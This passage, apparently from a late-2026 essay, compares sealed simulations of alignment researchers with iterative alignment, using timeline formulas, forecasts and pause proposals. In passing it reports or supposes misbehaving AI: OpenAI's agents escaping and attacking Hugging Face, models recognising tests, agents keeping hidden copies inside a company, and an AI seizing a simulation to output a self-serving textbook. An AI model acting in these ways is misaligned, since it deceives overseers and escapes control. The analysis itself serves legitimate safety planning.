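Researchers in a sealed simulation would lose nearly all contact with the outside world. Suppose the organisation in the fifty-person plan had sealed its researchers in at the start of June 2026 and opened the simulation six months later. The researchers would have experienced 500 years without hearing about the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6.1's failed tests, or its successor's greater ability to recognise tests. They would be experts on the AI of May 2026 but would have to guess about later developments.

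They could take copies of existing models with them and study those for centuries, which would have some value. Small experiments would be slow but possible. At 1,000 times real speed, one of Chen's half-hour training runs would take 500 subjective hours, or about three weeks, and a full 48-hour search would take five and a half years. Over 500 years, the community could run about ninety such searches one after another, or more if it had enough chips to run several at once. Experiments on the largest models would be out of reach for most plans, as the earlier estimates of computing power showed.

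Researchers in a sealed simulation could perhaps find a general theory of alignment, which a defender might say shouldn't depend on this year's models. But without new experiments, they could also keep refining a false theory. Physicists sealed off in 1880 with libraries but no new apparatus might have reached relativity by thought alone, or they might have spent 500 years improving the theory of the aether and sent out a textbook that was internally consistent but wrong.

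The other way to get contact is to build advanced AI inside the simulation. The researchers could then train a system, watch it fail, and try again without putting anyone outside at immediate risk. This is probably the idea's most attractive feature, because a failure that would be irreversible in the real world might destroy only one simulation. Such a failure would still be terrible for the simulated people if they were conscious, and an organisation would have to consider that before planning repeated failures.

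Nobody outside could tell a failed simulation from a successful one. An AI that took over inside would control the only output, and it could write a persuasive textbook on building AI that shared its aims. A community that never built AI might be mistaken, but it would not be hostile. The seal would also keep out help. When OpenAI's agents escaped, people at several organisations could investigate and shut things down, whereas fifty sealed-in researchers would face a misaligned superintelligence alone. And if the hardware can run that superintelligence, the organisation already has the dangerous AI it hoped to understand first.

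### The two plans on the same questions

| Question | Sealed simulation | Iterative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Is partial success useful? | Rarely, except for short predictions | Usually |
| Can people see and correct errors? | Only those inside, until the end | Yes, if a test reveals them in time |
| Can outsiders check the output? | Proofs, but little of the judgement behind them | Most tests, if the developer gives access |
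| Does it need unproven technology? | From the beginning | In its later turns |

Partial success is less useful in sealed simulation than in iterative alignment. A brain emulation that behaves normally for only ten minutes can't write a textbook, and an AI that pursues almost the right formula may still be catastrophic. A predictor that works for a month would be useful, but mainly if the simulation were no longer sealed. In iterative alignment, a method that removes a quarter of a model's sycophancy is an improvement that others can build on. But partial success can also be dangerous, because developers are more likely to give more power to a model that passes most of its tests.

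Iterative alignment is, in principle, easier for outsiders to check than a sealed simulation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators access comparable to that of a company's own alignment researchers. They could test new alignment techniques and examine checkpoints throughout training. They could also look for a worrying tendency that rises and then falls sharply, which might mean the model has lost it or learned to hide it. Outsiders could not examine a sealed community this way without breaking the seal.

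The output of emulated researchers might be easier to trust in some respects. Bowkis and colleagues' concerns about research done by AI agents include errors shaped by the pursuit of human approval, mistakes no person would make, and blind spots shared across agents. Fifty emulated people would have much less of each problem if the emulation software didn't introduce a common fault. But their readers would face 25,000 researcher-years of work containing concepts new to everyone outside the simulation. Predicted researchers would lack most of these advantages, since they would all come from one model.

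They would also need to recognise when to abandon an approach, an ability that current models lack. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could run experiments for days but didn't recognise when to give up on an approach, and a community with that weakness could waste centuries. A predictor trained to continue a good researcher's notes might do better, because good researchers change their minds, but nobody has shown that it would.

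Iterative alignment can begin with the models and staff that companies already have, but it will eventually need new methods. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for judgements that people can't reliably check. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill transfers, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can assess. Developers don't yet have a way to predict when skills transfer, or a satisfactory way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are linked.

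The loop is weakest at those judgements, which a sealed simulation is supposed to supply. Emulated people might make them well, because they would be human experts with plenty of time and no training to please a reviewer, but nobody can emulate a person yet. A predictor is much closer to existing technology, but before relying on its conclusions, people would have to solve the problem of checking its judgement, which they also face in the loop.

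## Which plan could be ready in time

A sealed simulation is useful only if its answer arrives while people can still act on it. What it buys is therefore a matter of subtracting dates:

subjective years gained = s × (D − R − C), or zero if the bracket is not positive

Here s is the simulation's speed compared with real time, D is the date of danger, R is the date when the simulation is ready to start, and C is the time people need to check the result and apply it.

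Suppose a simulation runs at 100 times normal speed and is ready six months before the date of danger, and its users need three months to check its work. That leaves 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 years of running time, enough for 25 subjective years of research. Each month of delay removes a little over eight of those years, so a three-month delay removes all of them. A simulation that is ready a day after the date of danger provides no useful research, however fast it runs.

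Assuming a fixed C overstates the gain from fast simulations, because 500 years of work takes longer to check than five. If people need k years to check each subjective year, the gain becomes s(D − R)/(1 + ks). In the earlier example of the researcher and her predictor, one day of checking covered about 21 working days of predicted research. At that rate, a six-month lead yields 8.7 subjective years of work at 100 times real speed, and no speed can yield more than 10.5. Beyond a certain point, a team would gain more from faster checking than from more chips.

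### Choosing the date of danger

People often mean different things by "timelines". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes four events: the arrival of an AI with certain abilities, the time when AI research passes out of human hands, the point of no return, and a visible takeover. In the formula, D should be the last date on which the simulation's answer could still change what people build. That date is close to the point of no return and may come well after the first dangerous AI arrives.

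The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated that AI would take either 1 year or 1.75 years to get from automating software engineering to superintelligence. The estimates differ because two forecasters disagree about one number, the rate at which AI improves at "research taste" (the skill of choosing promising ideas and experiments). In a simulation running at 100 times real speed, the difference amounts to 75 subjective years.

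D could also come early for the organisation running the simulation. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, expects that within six months the leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). A simulation on that company's machines might then no longer be sealed, even if everyone outside was still safe.

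### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's August update defines one milestone, the automated coder, as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team in the world working without AI. The group defines general AI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

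These forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner than they did a year ago. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. They put the chance of general AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

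An 11-week investigation inside Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, changed their minds most. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Before the report, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

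They then projected the trend in several ways, which put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date comes from their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate. The latest comes from extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Most of the methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the main index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. METR saw nothing that would stop progress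 in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about that.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, and he finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the well-known forecasts implied. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released the same kind of detail.

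So the two sides are partly describing different companies and different kinds of work. Both could be right if AI is improving very quickly at tasks with a clear score and slowly at everything else. The slower progress matters more for judging a sealed simulation, because the simulated researchers would have to make the judgements that nobody can score.

Other forecasts fall in between or later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano says that AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two, and that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. The 2026 memo on brain emulation expected general AI later, in five to ten years. Halstead, who signed the November update, had given a 20% chance in August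 that even the automated coder would arrive after January 2035.

The companies have published targets and warning lines rather than forecasts. OpenAI wants an AI that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's warning line is the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and it said in August that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the line already. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

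Forecasts made in a single year therefore range from early 2027 to the mid-2030s. Lifland's median moved by about three years in one update, which is six times the lead in the example above. Nobody can use forecasts like these to schedule a plan that has to be ready six months before the danger arrives.

### One calendar

The calendar below gives the most favourable published date wherever there is one.

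| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents help to correct known alignment failures | Now | Happening |
| A predictor continues one researcher's work for a month, with her checking it | 2027 | Guess |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Forecast by Lifland and colleagues |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| A predictor carries on good research for decades | About when the superhuman AI researcher arrives, or later | Guess |
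| Human brain emulation with the help of general AI | Six months to more than a year after general AI | Forecast in the 2026 memo |
| Generic human brain emulation without that help | Late 2040s | Schons's forecast, which he calls optimistic |
| Emulation of a particular researcher | None | Nobody has offered a date |
| An AI that reliably pursues a formal goal | None | Nobody has a method |

Unaided brain emulation would arrive more than a decade too late on any of these forecasts, so how fast it runs is irrelevant. With the help of general AI, it might just fit between automated coding and superintelligence. Suppose, generously, that the AI can start on emulation as soon as coding is automated, that the job takes six months, and that checking the researchers' results takes another three. If superintelligence follows automated coding by 1 to 1.75 years, that leaves between three months and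 a year to run the simulation. At the memo's limit of five times real speed, the simulated researchers get between 15 months and five years of working time. If the emulation takes a year to build, they get at most two and a half years and possibly none. An ordinary research group could have done that much work without a simulation if it had started a few years earlier.

The learned predictor has a different difficulty, because a model that can carry on excellent research for decades without help is very close to the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman researcher. R and D therefore fall at about the same time, and better forecasts of AI progress would not separate them. The bracket can be positive only if people use the model well between its arrival and the point of no return, or if they settle for shorter predictions from weaker models.

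With a formal goal, the formula hardly affects whether the plan is ready in time, because the AI acts before anyone has the researchers' answer. The AI's builders have to finish before someone else launches a dangerous AI, and Orthogonal itself expects to fail at this in most possible futures.

Iterative alignment has no single deadline, because each correction is useful when it comes, but it works less well when progress speeds up. As Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each faster cycle leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next one. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months and needs two months to assess it, which leaves four months to correct whatever the assessment finds. If development becomes twice as fast and assessment doesn't, one month is left. AI can speed up some of the assessment, but then people rely more on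 the systems they are assessing.

### A spread of dates instead of one

A plan that would be ready too late if AI were certain to become dangerous on a particular date, and so would be worthless, may still be ready in time in some possible futures if that date is uncertain.

Halstead's August figures for the automated coder make a convenient example, although his later forecast has overtaken them. They gave 60% to dates before January 2030, 20% to the following five years, and 20% to later ones. Treat these as chances for the date of danger, and let 2028, 2032 and 2040 stand for the three periods. An invented simulation will be ready at the start of 2035, will run at 100 times real speed, and will need a year of checking. It comes too late in the first two cases, but in the third it has four years to run:

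expected subjective years = 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 × (2040 − 2035 − 1) = 80

The average of 80 years is misleading, because no possible future contains 80 years of research. The researchers get either 400 years or nothing.

Comparing the plan with iteration requires an estimate of how much the simulation would help if it were ready in time. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being on time, a 30% chance of working if it is, and would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if it works. Its expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.2 percentage points. Suppose also that the same money spent on iterative alignment would lower the chance by 2 points regardless of which date is right. Iteration is then the better investment, but the simulation still has considerable value, and it would match iteration if its chance of working were 50%.

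All of these values are invented, and three corrections would probably make the simulation look worse. First, a forecaster who accepts the November update should give less weight to late dates. If the chance of danger after 2035 is 5% instead of 20%, the benefit falls to 0.3 points. Second, the date of readiness and the date of danger are linked. If AI progress is slow enough to postpone the danger until 2040, AI will also have given less help with scanning, tracing and modelling brains, so the simulation will probably be late too. If it were ready in 2038, the 400 years would shrink to 100. Third, iteration also benefits when danger comes late, because developers get more rounds of correction, but the comparison gives it the same 2 points in every case.

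A hundred researchers usually achieve more on a neglected problem than they would by joining the thousands already working on a popular one. A funder that already spends heavily on iteration might therefore do some good by putting a small share of its money into a long shot like the simulation, as insurance against a long wait. Mowshowitz says a good plan must not require time beyond 2027, but must still work if the crucial events come later. A sealed simulation does not meet the first requirement, so it could only be the part of a wider plan that deals with late dates.

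### What delay would change

A delay helps a late simulation plan only if it pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI (D) by more than it pushes back the simulation (R). A ban on training more capable AI would do this for a plan based on brain scanning, which could continue, but it would delay a learned predictor by as much as the AI the predictor was meant to forestall.

| Plan | Pauses of weeks, as in 2026 | One or two extra years | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
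|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | No effect | Better brain maps | Possible if AI experts do much of the work |
| Learned predictor | A few more tests | Time to test predictions of months | Long predictions, if the rules allow such a capable model |
| Formal goal | No effect | More theory | Much more theory, but no permission to launch |
| Iterative alignment | Time to correct a known fault | Several careful rounds | Many rounds, with AI experts helping |

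In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and replaced a shelved model in under two months. A finished simulation running at 100 times real speed would fit nearly four years of research into two weeks, but nobody had one. The pauses helped only the people correcting existing models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for longer. In September he called on the industry to slow down, hoping to gain an extra year or two for safety measures to catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that he made the call while METR was at Anthropic measuring the speed-up. The two are compatible, since a company can sincerely want a slowdown but keep accelerating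 until its rivals agree to one.

There has been some movement towards an agreement. *AI #188*, by thezvi, explains that the White House accord of September gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. *AI #196*, also by thezvi, reports that by late November OpenAI was proposing a way to measure the pace of progress. Developers would publish how much their models' perplexity falls during pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. This measure would be awkward for the predictor route, because that plan needs better prediction and a limit on falling perplexity would restrict it.

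On present forecasts, two extra years would not be enough to make any of the sealed plans ready in time. They would let a laboratory find out whether a model can predict a month of good research, and perhaps six months, which nobody has yet shown. Iterative alignment would benefit more than the other plans, because developers could use the extra time immediately.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a delay as long as a sealed simulation needs. In July it called for postponing superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The project's *AI 2040* presents this recommendation as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to hold back superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the result as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

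The proposal already has its own plan for the decade. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes it. Developers would first build systems in which separately trained AIs monitor one another. They would then use better data, redesigned training and tools for examining models' internal workings to make AIs that match top human experts and are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs, perhaps thinking much faster than people, would do alignment research and try to develop systems that people can understand or prove safe.

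That workforce would effectively be a simulated research community. It would have the numbers and the speed, and people could still question it, correct it and give it new experiments. An organisation that also wanted a sealed community would have to explain what the seal adds. One possible benefit is independence, because fifty emulated humans who had no contact with the AI experts might notice if those experts had learned to tell people what they wanted to hear.

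A decade would also give emulation its best chance. Suppose expert-level AI arrives in 2032 and helps produce emulated researchers by 2034, and people reserve a year for checking before superintelligence in 2040. The researchers would have five years to work, or 25 subjective years at five times real speed and 500 at 100 times. But an agreement of this kind would have to restrict large computing projects, and a sealed simulation would look much like those projects from the outside. Inspectors would need to examine the program before it started and then make sure for years that nobody had replaced it with AI training.

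The plan's obvious weakness is that the delay depends on two rival governments cooperating. Nicholas Decker, the economics blogger who preferred to patch faults as they appear, thought this was impractical. Kokotajlo recommends the plan but doesn't predict that anyone will follow it, and he expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

### Uses after dangerous AI exists

A simulation that is ready only after AI becomes dangerous can still be useful if catastrophe does not follow immediately. For example, if an enforced pause begins after companies have built transformative AI, the simulation has to be ready by the end of the pause. This would require developers to keep their most capable systems switched off or tightly controlled, governments to enforce the pause on everyone, and the organisation to get permission to use a great deal of hardware.

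A sealed run is badly suited to a pause that might end without warning, because the researchers deliver nothing until they finish. Suppose the pause has a constant 10% yearly rate of collapse, building the simulation takes two years, and checking takes one. At s times real speed, a run of L subjective years finishes in time with probability:

e^(−0.1 × (2 + L/s + 1))

At five times real speed, a run of 50 subjective years takes ten years of clock time and has a 27% chance of being useful. A run of ten subjective years has a 61% chance. The organisation would do better to plan several short runs than one long one, with each run starting from the checked results of the last, but it would have to break the seal after each run.

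Living researchers could also work throughout the pause, so the simulation helps only if the unsolved problems require so much sequential work that those researchers would run out of time.

The other late use of a simulation is to work on questions of value. Suppose developers have solved the technical problem, so that a superintelligent AI does what its users intend, waits when they ask it to and accepts correction. People would still have to decide what to ask of it, including how to share its benefits, what they owe to animals and digital minds, and how much power, if any, to hand over to AI, which people were already arguing about in November 2026. A simulated community with centuries to think about these questions might reach better answers than a committee working to a deadline.

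By then the bootstrapping objection is much weaker, because the dangerous machine exists and is safe. If the AI can keep the world stable, there is also no need to hurry. Living people can take as long as they like over these questions, and everyone can take part. There are still two reasons to simulate the discussion. People go on dying and resources go unused while the world waits, and a seal might protect the discussion from propaganda and from the AI's own influence.

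Such a simulation would depend on reproducing particular people's judgement, and current predictions of individuals are weakest there. The people outside would also have to accept the choice of participants and have a way to reject the answer. A bad simulation would waste only time and computing power if they treated the answer as advice, but if the AI acted on it automatically, a slight bias in the fifty simulated researchers could become permanent policy.
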